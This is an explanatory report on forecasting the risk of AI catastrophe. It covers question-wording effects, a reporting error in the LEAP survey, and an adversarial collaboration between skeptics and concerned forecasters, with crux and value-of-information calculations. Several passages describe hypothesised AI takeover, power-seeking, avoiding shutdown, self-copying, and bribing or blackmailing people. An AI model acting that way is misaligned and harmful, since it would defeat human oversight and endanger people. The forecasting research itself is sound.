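The examples had at least some influence. When the organizers removed the rarest ones from the list, several people chose the rarest one left. Karger suggests that these people may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or that they may just be trying to say the risk is very low, in which case the number they pick means little.

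The format of a question changes the gap between two groups only if it affects them differently. If the "1 in X" format divided everybody's odds by 1,000, the experts' odds of extinction from AI would still be eight times the superforecasters'. When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute had not yet tried this format on experts or superforecasters.

The new format would probably shift the experts' and superforecasters' estimates less than it shifted the public's, because most of the experts already had a considered view of the risk and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. But the public's estimates moved so far that even a much smaller effect could matter. If the new format cut the experts' median by a factor of 10,000 and the superforecasters' by a factor of 1,000, the medians would be about 1 in 333,000 and 1 in 263,000. The gap would be almost gone, and the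 superforecasters would be very slightly more worried than the experts.

### Is the lower answer the better one?

A list of very rare events can pull answers down, just as a scale from 0 to 100 can pull them up, so the lower numbers aren't necessarily closer to the truth than the percentages. Some people chose the rarest example available, whatever it was, which suggests that the list did pull answers down.

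Researchers can compare question formats by testing them on events whose frequency they already know. Karger mentions deaths from lightning, bee stings and falling fridges. Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading a large experiment of this kind at the time of the interview. After a few hundred people had given forecasts, some formats were producing more accurate answers about rare events than others, though Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up.

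Even a clear result might not carry over to questions about extinction. Deaths from lightning are rare, so any format that pushes answers down will look accurate when tested on lightning. Experts and superforecasters disagree about whether extinction from AI is also that rare. If the true risk is 3%, a format that prompts people to compare it with lightning will make their estimates worse. A fair test therefore needs both very rare events and events with a probability of a few percent or more, and Atanasov's experiment covers both ranges.

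### Wording effects among AI researchers

Question wording affects experts' answers too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of a 2023 survey in which AI Impacts gave each researcher one of three similar questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment.

| What the question asked about | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 5% |
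| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 10% |

The 10% median is odd, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome and so can't be more likely than all the ways together. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted themselves, but similar groups of consistent people should not have produced these medians. Naming a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. Chance is a less likely explanation, because the 2022 survey had produced the same medians of 5% and 10%.

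Adding the 100-year limit did not change the median, perhaps because most researchers were already thinking about this century. A time limit matters more when respondents disagree about timing, as AI-risk skeptics and worried participants did in a 2023 study that brought them together.

Rounding makes the effect of the wording look larger than it is. Many people choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a modest share of respondents change their answers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. That range is only 13 percentage points, but it crosses 50%, which is enough to double the median.

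The wording of the question changed the odds by a factor of about 2, compared with a factor of 8 between the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters. A wording effect of that size can mislead anyone who compares surveys that asked different questions, but it can't explain the XPT's gap, because both groups there answered the same question.

Wording had a larger effect on the researchers' forecasts of AI progress. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about fully automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

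### The LEAP reporting error

Sometimes a sound question is misreported. On November 10, 2025, Murphy and colleagues published the first LEAP results. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI in 2030 would most closely match the "rapid progress" scenario, and a 28% chance for "slow progress". But these figures were forecasts of vote shares. The institute had asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress made by then. It hadn't asked how likely either scenario was.

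Yarrow Bouchard (2025), who first raised the problem in the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...*, compares it to an election. If a model predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning could easily be 80% or 90%, rather than 55%.

The fullest account comes from a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Adapting titotal's example, take an expert who thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. This expert expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The expected share of votes for "rapid" is

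0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

so the right answer to the institute's question is 36%, although the expert's probability is 23%. The reverse calculation is more striking. If an expert with the same opinion of the panel answered 23%, that expert's probability of rapid progress would be only about 4%.

Nobody knows how many experts reasoned like this. The question was about three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and titotal reports that one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. So some respondents gave a vote share and others probably gave a probability, and rewriting the report can't separate the two kinds of answer.

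By December 2, the institute had revised the report and its online announcement. None of the figures changed, but the text now describes the 23% and the 28% as the shares of panelists that the average expert expects to choose each scenario.

The correction does undermine one comparison between groups. The public expected less AI progress than the experts did in 71% of Murphy and colleagues' comparisons, but on this question the public's average for "rapid" was 26% and the experts' was 23%. The original report's interpretation was that laypeople gave the rapid scenario more weight, but the difference may only show that some of them were guessing. Someone who doesn't know might give each of the three scenarios a one-third chance, the three-way version of "fifty-fifty". If about three in ten laypeople did that and the rest answered as the experts did, the public's average would be 26%.

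The mistake also matters for estimates of catastrophe, because combining the experts' 2026 risk forecasts for slow and rapid progress into one number requires the probability of rapid progress, which the 2025 figure doesn't provide.

In the institute's defense, Karger told titotal that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts this and notes that the error concerned one question out of 18. The odd wording was also meant to produce forecasts that could be scored, since people may disagree in 2030 about whether progress has been rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. titotal suggests asking for the probability directly and adding a separate question about the panel that the institute can score.

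In its 2026 question about AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that most of the panel would agree, so respondents couldn't confuse a probability with a share of votes. Their answers still depended partly on how much they trusted the panel's judgment.

Bouchard also objected to the scenarios, because even the slow one seemed to describe something close to AGI. One of the report's authors replied that some panelists thought the world had already reached the slow scenario. People can therefore give the same answer to this question while imagining very different levels of AI.

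### Which comparisons are safest

The safest comparisons are between groups that answered the same question, in the same format, at the same time. The XPT's experts and superforecasters did, so question wording can't explain the eightfold difference between their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, unless the two groups use small numbers differently. The experts, superforecasters and laypeople within a single wave of LEAP can also be compared this way.

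Comparing the XPT's experts with AI Impacts' researchers, or with LEAP's experts in 2026, is riskier because the questions differed. The worst mistake would be to compare the public's "1 in X" answer with the experts' percentage. That would make laypeople's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI look about 900,000 times lower than the experts', although the medians in percentages are 2% for laypeople and 3% for experts.

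The "rapid progress" question met all three conditions and still produced a misleading comparison, because respondents probably understood it in different ways. Researchers could guard against this by asking each group every question in two formats, as a percentage and as "1 in X". If the experts' odds of extinction were still about eight times the superforecasters' in the "1 in X" format, that would be good evidence of a real disagreement about the risk. If the ratio fell to nearly 1, most of the gap would have come from the percentage format.

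## Do the two sides agree once they understand each other's arguments?

The XPT's experts and superforecasters may have continued to disagree about AI because the poor conditions for debate kept them from understanding each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this explanation in a second study in April and May 2023. The study was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together, under neutral moderators, to find what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the results. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the December issue of *Risk Analysis*.

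### Eight weeks of supervised argument

The institute recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The skeptics were XPT participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, the researchers sought people who would probably put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Rosenberg and colleagues classify everyone in the concerned group as a domain expert, so "expert" here means someone who studies AI risk, not necessarily someone who builds AI systems.

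All 22 forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and prosperous wouldn't count.

The skeptics prepared by reading *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and related work on AI risk. Most also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. The two tried to summarize each other's views, then looked for events that might change their minds. Moderators led about 35 of these one-hour calls. They also ran an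 online forum and stepped in when an exchange turned combative.

The median skeptic worked 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant worked 31. This is partly because the concerned group had no matching course of skeptical reading, so the study was a better test of whether skeptics could be persuaded than of whether concerned participants could.

### How far the forecasts moved

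| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. The concerned group's median odds were 333 times the skeptics' at the start and 208 times at the end.

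Most of the 22 participants changed their estimates. Six concerned participants lowered theirs and five skeptics raised theirs, so half the group moved toward the other camp. Four skeptics moved further away, six people didn't move, and the remaining skeptic only corrected a typing error. There were no dramatic conversions, which is normal for this kind of exercise. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

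The reasons people gave suggest that the discussion had even less effect than the small changes in forecasts imply. Three of the six concerned participants who changed their forecasts cited policy responses. One halved a forecast of 60%, partly because the public and politicians had begun to take the danger seriously in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. This person would have heard that news without the study. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about how governments would regulate AI. Skeptics had been making the same point, so the discussion may have contributed to this change.

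Of the other three, one gave no reason. Another dropped from 65% to 55% after the forum discussions but wasn't much calmer, having come to put about 10% on futures in which AI takes over without immediately killing everyone. The clearest case of a new fact changing anyone's mind was the last participant, who had been reasoning from what happened to other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared. This participant went from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding evidence that those species had fared less badly than expected.

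One skeptic raised their forecast after noticing an inconsistency. On a call, they suggested there was about a 50% chance that their forecast would change in the next seven years, and that the change would almost certainly be upward. But a consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, because it should already reflect anything they expect to learn. The skeptic saw the problem and raised the forecast tenfold. They then raised it again, to one in a million, by their own account with "very little in the way of logic" behind the second increase.

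### Could each side state the other's case?

At the end of the project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone to name the three best arguments for each side. They then compared the arguments each side gave for its own view with the ones its opponents gave for that view.

| Argument | Whose argument | Did the other camp name it? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 would need many things to go wrong | Skeptics | Yes |
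| Killing everyone is very hard, even if killing many people isn't | Skeptics | Yes |
| The case for danger is mostly theory, with few real examples | Skeptics | Yes |
| People will probably learn to control AI | Skeptics | Yes |
| There is little reason to think AI would want to harm people | Skeptics | Only in passing |
| 2100 is too soon | Skeptics | Only in passing |
| Survival would need many things to go right | Concerned | No |
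| Past frequencies are a poor guide to unprecedented technology | Concerned | Yes |
| AI is progressing quickly | Concerned | Yes |
| AI systems with different goals will tend to seek power | Concerned | Yes |
| Making AI pursue the goals people intend is a hard, unsolved problem | Concerned | Yes |
| Competition gives AI developers reasons to be careless | Concerned | Yes |

Some of the summaries went beyond listing points. Blake, a skeptic (the researchers gave everyone an alias), wrote the concerned camp's case as a member of that camp might, including a complaint about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness". Stella, who was concerned, made a more developed argument for the skeptics' side than most skeptics did. Stella wrote that if AI improves gradually, there may be many systems of similar ability with different interests, and they may have reason to uphold the existing order, which could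 make it hard for a single AI to overthrow everyone else.

These results make it hard to argue that skeptics give low risk estimates because nobody has explained the danger to them. They don't rule out a deeper failure of understanding, since people can repeat an argument accurately without grasping why others find it convincing. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that a deeper understanding may exist and may take longer than eight weeks to acquire. The researchers also judged the match between the lists themselves. A stricter test would ask outsiders to distinguish a camp's own statements from its opponents' imitations.

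Seven of the 11 skeptics said they were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied, while six of the concerned were satisfied with the skeptics and three were dissatisfied. Some participants still thought the other side misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in the report's summary, which fits better than "strong", the word they use in its conclusion.

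The skeptics did completely miss one argument, that survival would need many things to go right. A commenter on *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post announcing the study, noticed the omission and thought this gap described the disagreement better than the researchers' description.

### Two starting points

The missing argument reverses the one skeptics favor. Teshi, a concerned participant, called the two ways of thinking "default-success" and "default-failure". Skeptics assume humanity will survive unless a list of things goes wrong, and they multiply the probabilities of those things. Concerned people assume humanity will fail unless a list of things goes right.

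A forecaster's answer can depend heavily on whether they multiply the chances of the steps to extinction or of the conditions for survival. If extinction requires five steps, and a forecaster gives each a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of extinction is about 0.24%. Another forecaster might think survival requires three things and give each a 90% chance once the earlier ones are in place. The chance of survival is then about 73%, and the chance of extinction about 27%. Neither forecaster gives an extreme probability to any single step, yet their answers are roughly those of the two camps.

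Both methods can go wrong. A list of steps to extinction omits any route the forecaster hasn't thought of, and a list of conditions for survival omits the ways people might survive without meeting them. One skeptic worked through a series of steps to extinction published by the researcher Joe Carlsmith and got about 0.002%, a hundredth of their earlier forecast of 0.2%. They lowered their forecast only to 0.1%, partly because they were reluctant to forecast anything so close to zero.

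The two defaults rest on different precedents. Both camps agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics found it extraordinary that AI would, within 77 years, wipe out a species that had lasted for hundreds of thousands of years. They pointed to how long new technologies take to spread and to past scares such as the Y2K computer bug. The concerned camp found it extraordinary that people would go on surviving next to something smarter than themselves. They pointed out that humans had driven large mammals extinct on most continents after arriving there.

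The camps also gave different weight to theory. The best example is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. An AI with a harmless-sounding goal could then come into conflict with people. Most skeptics accepted that this was possible but said nobody had shown it was likely. Gus, a skeptic, put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought a few fellow skeptics would find even that high. Blake compared this to how humans treat cockroaches, asking who had ever tried to kill every one on Earth.

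The concerned answered that an AI wouldn't have to hate people to destroy them. It might use up the resources they live on, or remove them because they could build a rival AI. Not all of the concerned accepted that their case was a long chain of theory. Wesley thought it was simple: people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone, they are making progress, and they don't know how to control what it would want.

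Some of the disagreement seems to extend beyond AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, skeptics generally saw the world as more resilient to catastrophe, and the camps differed over how well humanity could coordinate to regulate AI. Karger told Rodriguez that the XPT had revealed a similar pattern, in which participants who rated one risk highly tended to rate the others highly too, even though nuclear war, pandemics and AI seem largely separate. Some people may be gloomier than others, or the risks may be connected, for instance if better AI makes biological weapons easier to build. Karger doesn't think the data can distinguish these explanations.

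### Where the gap narrows

James, a skeptic, said on a call that the forecast would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. The researchers explored this in a survey, suggested by another participant, about the next thousand years. It covered three bad outcomes from AI: human extinction, the loss of more than half the population, and a fall in well-being so severe that the median country would score below 4 out of 10 on a standard measure of how people rate their lives. The median country in 2020–2022, Bolivia, scored about 5.7. The table compares the answers with those to the narrower questions.

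| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned | Skeptics | Concerned odds ÷ skeptics' odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 208 |
| More than 60% of humanity dying within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 47 |
| Any of the bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 6.5 |
| Any of them between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% | 0.2 |
| Any of them between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% | 0.04 |
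| Any of them within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.6 |

Over a thousand years the two camps almost agree. Most of the change comes from the wider range of harms, which by itself divides the ratio of the odds by about 32. The longer period divides it by a further 4 or so. The concerned put nearly all of their probability before 2100, and the skeptics put most of theirs after it. (The skeptics' three separate periods add up to nearly 40% instead of 30%, because medians from different questions don't have to add up. Either total is close to the concerned group's.)

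The two camps agree less than the totals suggest, because they fear different things. Most of the risk the skeptics see before 2100 is of human misery rather than extinction. They gave a 4% chance that people would use AI to make life wretched, for example through a global surveillance state, which is twice the concerned group's figure. They gave well under 0.1% to the three kinds of extinction combined. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that a powerful AI would intentionally cause extinction, about 800 times the skeptics' figure for that outcome. For later centuries, the researchers asked only about all bad outcomes combined, so nobody knows how much of the skeptics' 20% for 2200 to 3023 is extinction and how much is unhappiness.

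The two sides also disagreed about the chance of 60% of humanity dying, which skeptics put at 1% and the other side put at 32%. Skeptics often argued that some people would survive almost anything, perhaps in remote places, and they thought mass death was about eight times as likely as an existential catastrophe. But the large gap that remained means the two sides disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive.

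The skeptics also expected AI to become powerful. They gave a 90% chance that by 2100 it would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work, and the concerned gave 88%. But the skeptics doubted that as much would follow from this. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics said never.

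The skeptics expected such a long delay mostly for practical reasons. They thought a small share of important tasks would still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars, and that physical skills would lag behind mental ones. They also gave a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, because of its cost or because people had decided against it. The concerned group replied that AI could act in the world without robots, by bribing or blackmailing people, and that once it matched human researchers it would speed up its own development.

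The 405-year gap may partly reflect the wording of the questions. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether "displaced" would cover people who followed the advice of AI systems that truly served them, or people who gradually turned themselves into AI. Several skeptics expected humans and AI to merge slowly, in ways that didn't fit any of the questions well.

### Is the rest a difference in priors?

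The median skeptic ended the study with odds of about 1 to 832 on an existential catastrophe, and the median concerned participant with odds of 1 to 4. To reach the concerned participant's odds, the skeptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 832/4, or 208. That is about four times the ratio for the positive medical test in the first section, and equivalent to nearly eight independent pieces of evidence, each twice as probable if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Over the eight weeks of the study, the median skeptic's odds rose by a factor of 1.2.

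The exact size of the remaining disagreement is uncertain because it depends heavily on the median skeptic's very low forecast. The skeptics differed much more from one another than from the concerned group. Their final forecasts ran from one in a million to 2%, a ratio of about 20,000 in odds, and it is hard to know what forecasters mean by the difference between two very small probabilities. Using the two groups' means instead of their medians lowers the likelihood ratio from 208 to about 68. The most worried skeptic, at 2%, almost agreed with the least worried member of the concerned group, at 2.4%.

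Rosenberg and colleagues lean toward priors as part of the explanation. They write that the groups started with different priors and that comments and conversations gave them little new evidence about what AI will do. This fits the lack of movement, but different priors can't be the full explanation. If they were, the two groups' odds would have changed by the same factor, as Ruth's and Omar's did. Instead, the concerned group's median odds fell by a quarter while the skeptics' rose by a fifth.

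The camps also disagreed about how much an argument should count as evidence. An argument should change a forecast only if it would be less likely to exist, or less convincing, if its conclusion were false. Blake suspected that people in the concerned camp spent too much time with like-minded people, inventing disasters that had little to do with reality. If so, clever arguments for doom would exist whether or not AI was dangerous, so they would be weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Stella instead pointed to the record of safety research. Many very competent people had worked on making AI safe and had made little progress, which would be surprising if the problem were easy.

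This could also be called a prior, a belief about how often arguments of a certain kind turn out to be right, but people could check it against the track record of past arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues want to study whether people who trust theoretical arguments with many steps make better or worse forecasts. The participant who changed a forecast because of the record of extinct human species also let evidence correct a starting point. If the remaining gap consists of priors, research could test at least some of them, though the kind of discussion these participants had could not.

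Distrust may also explain why the disagreement persisted. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that Aumann's theorem assumes each person knows the other to be rational. These participants openly doubted one another's reasoning. Gus said that if the worried researchers couldn't convince a skeptic now, their later changes of mind probably shouldn't convince one either. The study can't distinguish people who have different priors from people who share a prior but think the other side reasons badly.

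### Objections to the study

The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them can't be used to estimate the gap between experts and superforecasters in general. The skeptics had also kept their forecasts below 1% through the XPT, so they were among the people least likely to be moved by another round. In the discussion of the institute's forum post, one participant said that failing to convince skeptics chosen for their disagreement was very different from failing to convince superforecasters chosen at random.

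Another participant, one of the two domain experts among the skeptics, thought the result was still informative because the skeptics could have started low and then risen by a few points as they found holes in their early thinking, but they hadn't. A forecaster who had worked on the XPT added that its superforecasters weren't chosen for skepticism, and four months of argument had barely moved them either, as Karger and colleagues found. Nobody has tested ordinary superforecasters under the better conditions of 2023. The forecaster expected that they wouldn't have moved, which is plausible.

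Open Philanthropy's role is a separate worry. It paid for the study, its staff recommended many of the concerned participants and some of the skeptics' reading, and its researchers would have judged whether AI had caused a catastrophe. Eleven people who know the same funder and probably read the same authors count for less than 11 independent opinions. On the other hand, critics of the XPT had complained that nobody in it could argue well that AI is dangerous, and asking the people who fund the field is a sensible way to find its best advocates. Choosing participants this way suits a test of persuasion, though it would be a bad way to find out what AI experts think.

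Group loyalty may also have kept the forecasts from changing. Both camps said they would take notice if people they respected changed their minds by 2030, but much less notice if the other side's authorities did. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly reasonable, since a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new evidence, but they can't exclude conformity. They also noticed that skeptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, and wondered whether skeptics were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. The participants took no personality test, so both ideas about personality are only impressions.

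The forecaster from the XPT suspected motivated reasoning, mainly on the concerned side. If AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by admitting that the risk is 2% or 3% instead of 0.1%. But someone who has defended a low forecast through two studies may also be reluctant to abandon it. Track records don't settle whom to trust, since several people on the concerned side had strong public records on short-range questions.

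It may be unfair to describe the concerned as people who trust theory. Another commenter argued that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because past evidence favors the other side. Nobody has ever built a superintelligent AI, a cheap and easily copied weapon that kills millions, or a supply chain that runs without people. Skeptics can simply point to this record, while the concerned must explain why the future will differ. Their preference for long arguments may therefore come from the position they are defending.

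The forecaster accepted the explanation but said it didn't help, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. The forecaster was more impressed by a short argument that creating agents more powerful than ourselves could end with them dominating us, as the history of empires suggests. Another commenter suggested that researchers check whether people concerned about AI also trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects, to see whether they generally think this way or make an exception for AI.

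## Would near-term events settle the disagreement?

The 22 participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration barely changed their views after eight weeks of argument. But if the skeptics and the concerned group disagreed mainly about what would happen by 2030, events could show who was right. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by asking both camps to look for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, which the researchers cut to 37 forecasting questions, all but one with a deadline around 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four, some of which were fuller versions of earlier ones.

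For each question, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 would be in that case. The researchers could then work out the estimate for a "no". Suppose Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, gives a crux a 35% chance of happening, and would put the catastrophe at 28% if it did. For Alice's estimates to average 20%, the estimate if the crux doesn't happen must be

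(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 ≈ 0.157

or 15.7%.

### How much one answer is worth

The *value of information* (VOI) of a crux is how much a person expects the answer to change their own estimate. ("Value" here has nothing to do with moral values.) A question scores well if it could go either way and the answer would make a large difference. With *C* for the crux and *U* for the catastrophe, the formula is

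VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

where P(U|C) is the probability of the catastrophe if the crux happens. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a new probability *p* is from an old one *q*:

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The logarithms are in base 10, and *D* is zero when the two probabilities are the same.

For Alice, the divergence is 0.00797 if the crux happens and 0.00267 if it doesn't, so

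VOI = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 ≈ 0.0045

That number means little unless it is compared with the value of the best possible question, whose answer would reveal with certainty whether the catastrophe will happen. Alice thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer would be yes, a divergence of log(1/0.20) = 0.699, and an 80% chance that it would be no, a divergence of log(1/0.80) = 0.097. The weighted average is 0.217, so Alice's crux is worth about 2.1% of the maximum, similar to the concerned group's best questions.

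Rosenberg and colleagues chose this measure because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a change from 15% to 18%. The formula only partly reflects this view. It counts the second change about nine times as heavily as the first, although the second is 30 times as large in percentage points. The crystal ball would be worth about 70 times as much to the median concerned participant, whose estimate is 25%, as to the median skeptic, whose estimate is 0.1%. To compare the two groups fairly, the researchers also express each score as a percentage of the person's own maximum.

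Many questions scored zero because the answer would not change a forecaster's estimate of the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the published data and code for the study, a skeptic called Eve puts the risk at 3% and gives a 15% chance that AI will play a large part in the worst cyberattacks before 2030. Eve's estimate would still be 3% if that happened.

### Would the answer bring two people closer?

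The answer to a crux can be informative for both sides and still leave them as far apart as before. The *value of discrimination* (VOD) measures how much the answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people's views, and it is negative if the gap is expected to widen.

The best-scoring crux of this kind was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find dangerous autonomous abilities in leading AI models by the end of 2030. The models would have to be able to make workable plans for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. On this question, the middle-ranking pair of opponents was Blake, a skeptic at 0.20%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9%.

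| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points | Yael's odds ÷ Blake's odds | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 148 | 0.493 |
| Evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 199 | 0.696 |
| Evaluators don't find them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 122 | 0.401 |
| Expected | | | 21.7 | | 0.466 |
| Expected narrowing | | | 4.6% | | 5.35% |

The divergence between Blake and Yael is D(Blake, Yael) plus D(Yael, Blake). Calculating its expected value requires a single probability that evaluators will find the abilities, but Blake says 15% and Yael says 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues multiply the two people's odds and take the square root, which gives a compromise probability of 22.2%. The expected divergence is then 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401 ≈ 0.466, 5.35% less than now. Applying the same weights to the percentage-point gaps gives an expected gap of 21.7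 points, 4.6% narrower than now. Rosenberg and colleagues instead report 21.48 points because they took 5.35% off the current gap of 22.7 points.

The two results differ because the divergence depends on odds as well as percentage points. It equals the gap in probability multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the odds, which for the present gap is 0.227 × log(148) = 0.493. If evaluators find nothing, the gap in points shrinks by 15%, but the divergence shrinks by 19% because the odds also move closer together. If they find the abilities, both measures grow, and the divergence grows more. The "no" answer carries more weight, so overall the divergence narrows slightly more than the gap in points.

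Either way, the gap narrows by only about a twentieth, and that depends on whose forecast is used. The expected gap is still 22.7 points using Yael's 31.5% forecast that the abilities will appear, and 20.9 points using Blake's 15%. Yael can't consistently expect to become less worried on average, and Blake's risk estimate is too small to affect the gap much. The expected narrowing therefore comes from Blake's belief that Yael is too confident that the abilities will appear.

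Resolving a crux can close the gap between two people who agree about everything else. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of extinction at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is about 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't, but Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Once they know whether it has happened, their estimates will nearly match. The participants searched for a crux like this but didn't find one.

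### What the 37 questions showed

The question about dangerous abilities, counting both the ten-minute and the one-hour versions, was the best for narrowing the gap for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. No other question was best for more than seven pairs. For the typical pair, 15 of the 37 questions would be expected to narrow the gap, 15 to widen it, and seven to make no difference.

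The cruxes that mattered most to one camp mostly didn't matter to the other. Here are some of the scores, as a percentage of the maximum value of information (VOI) for the median member of each group.

| Question, by 2030 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Will the median XPT superforecaster put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Will evaluators find dangerous autonomous abilities? | 0.90% | 1.35% |
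| Will top superforecasters be over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100? | 0.45% | 0% |
| Will three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates? | 0% | 2.43% |
| Will two major powers be officially at war for at least a year? | 0.00% | 2.04% |
| Will experts accept a theoretical solution to the problem of controlling AI's goals? | 0.01% | 1.51% |
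| Will US economic growth average at least 4% a year? | 0% | 0% |

Each camp's top question was whether people on its own side would change their minds. The skeptics' other leading questions concerned lethal technology and AI seeking power, which fits their view that killing everyone is hard and AI is unlikely to have that goal. The concerned group cared more about whether researchers could learn to control AI. So research that answered one camp's questions might not change the other camp's views.

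Over half of the participants in each group didn't think near-term US economic growth had any bearing on the risk from AI. Some pointed out that growth above 4% wouldn't be very surprising, since the United States had it during the internet boom of the late 1990s. The participants cared more about whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. For the concerned group, this question was 8.9% as informative as a question could be, which was higher than any question with a 2030 deadline. The concerned group gave such growth a 43% chance, and the skeptics gave it 2%. Ten participants thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control AI.

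The question about safety researchers halving their estimates would widen the gap for the typical pair the most, by 10.3%. Riley, who was concerned, would go from 30% to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't halve their estimates, so Riley would most likely move further from Claire. A question about whether the US government would adopt at least four of 12 listed AI policies would widen the typical gap by 7.1%.

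These scores are rough. The researchers repeatedly redrew random samples from their 11 members of each group to see how far the rankings depended on chance, and most of the skeptics' ranking was noise. Their top question held up fairly well, beating each of the others in about three quarters of the samples. One question asked whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on it, their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if this happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, which is below their starting estimate, so the same event had gone from raising their estimate to lowering it. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

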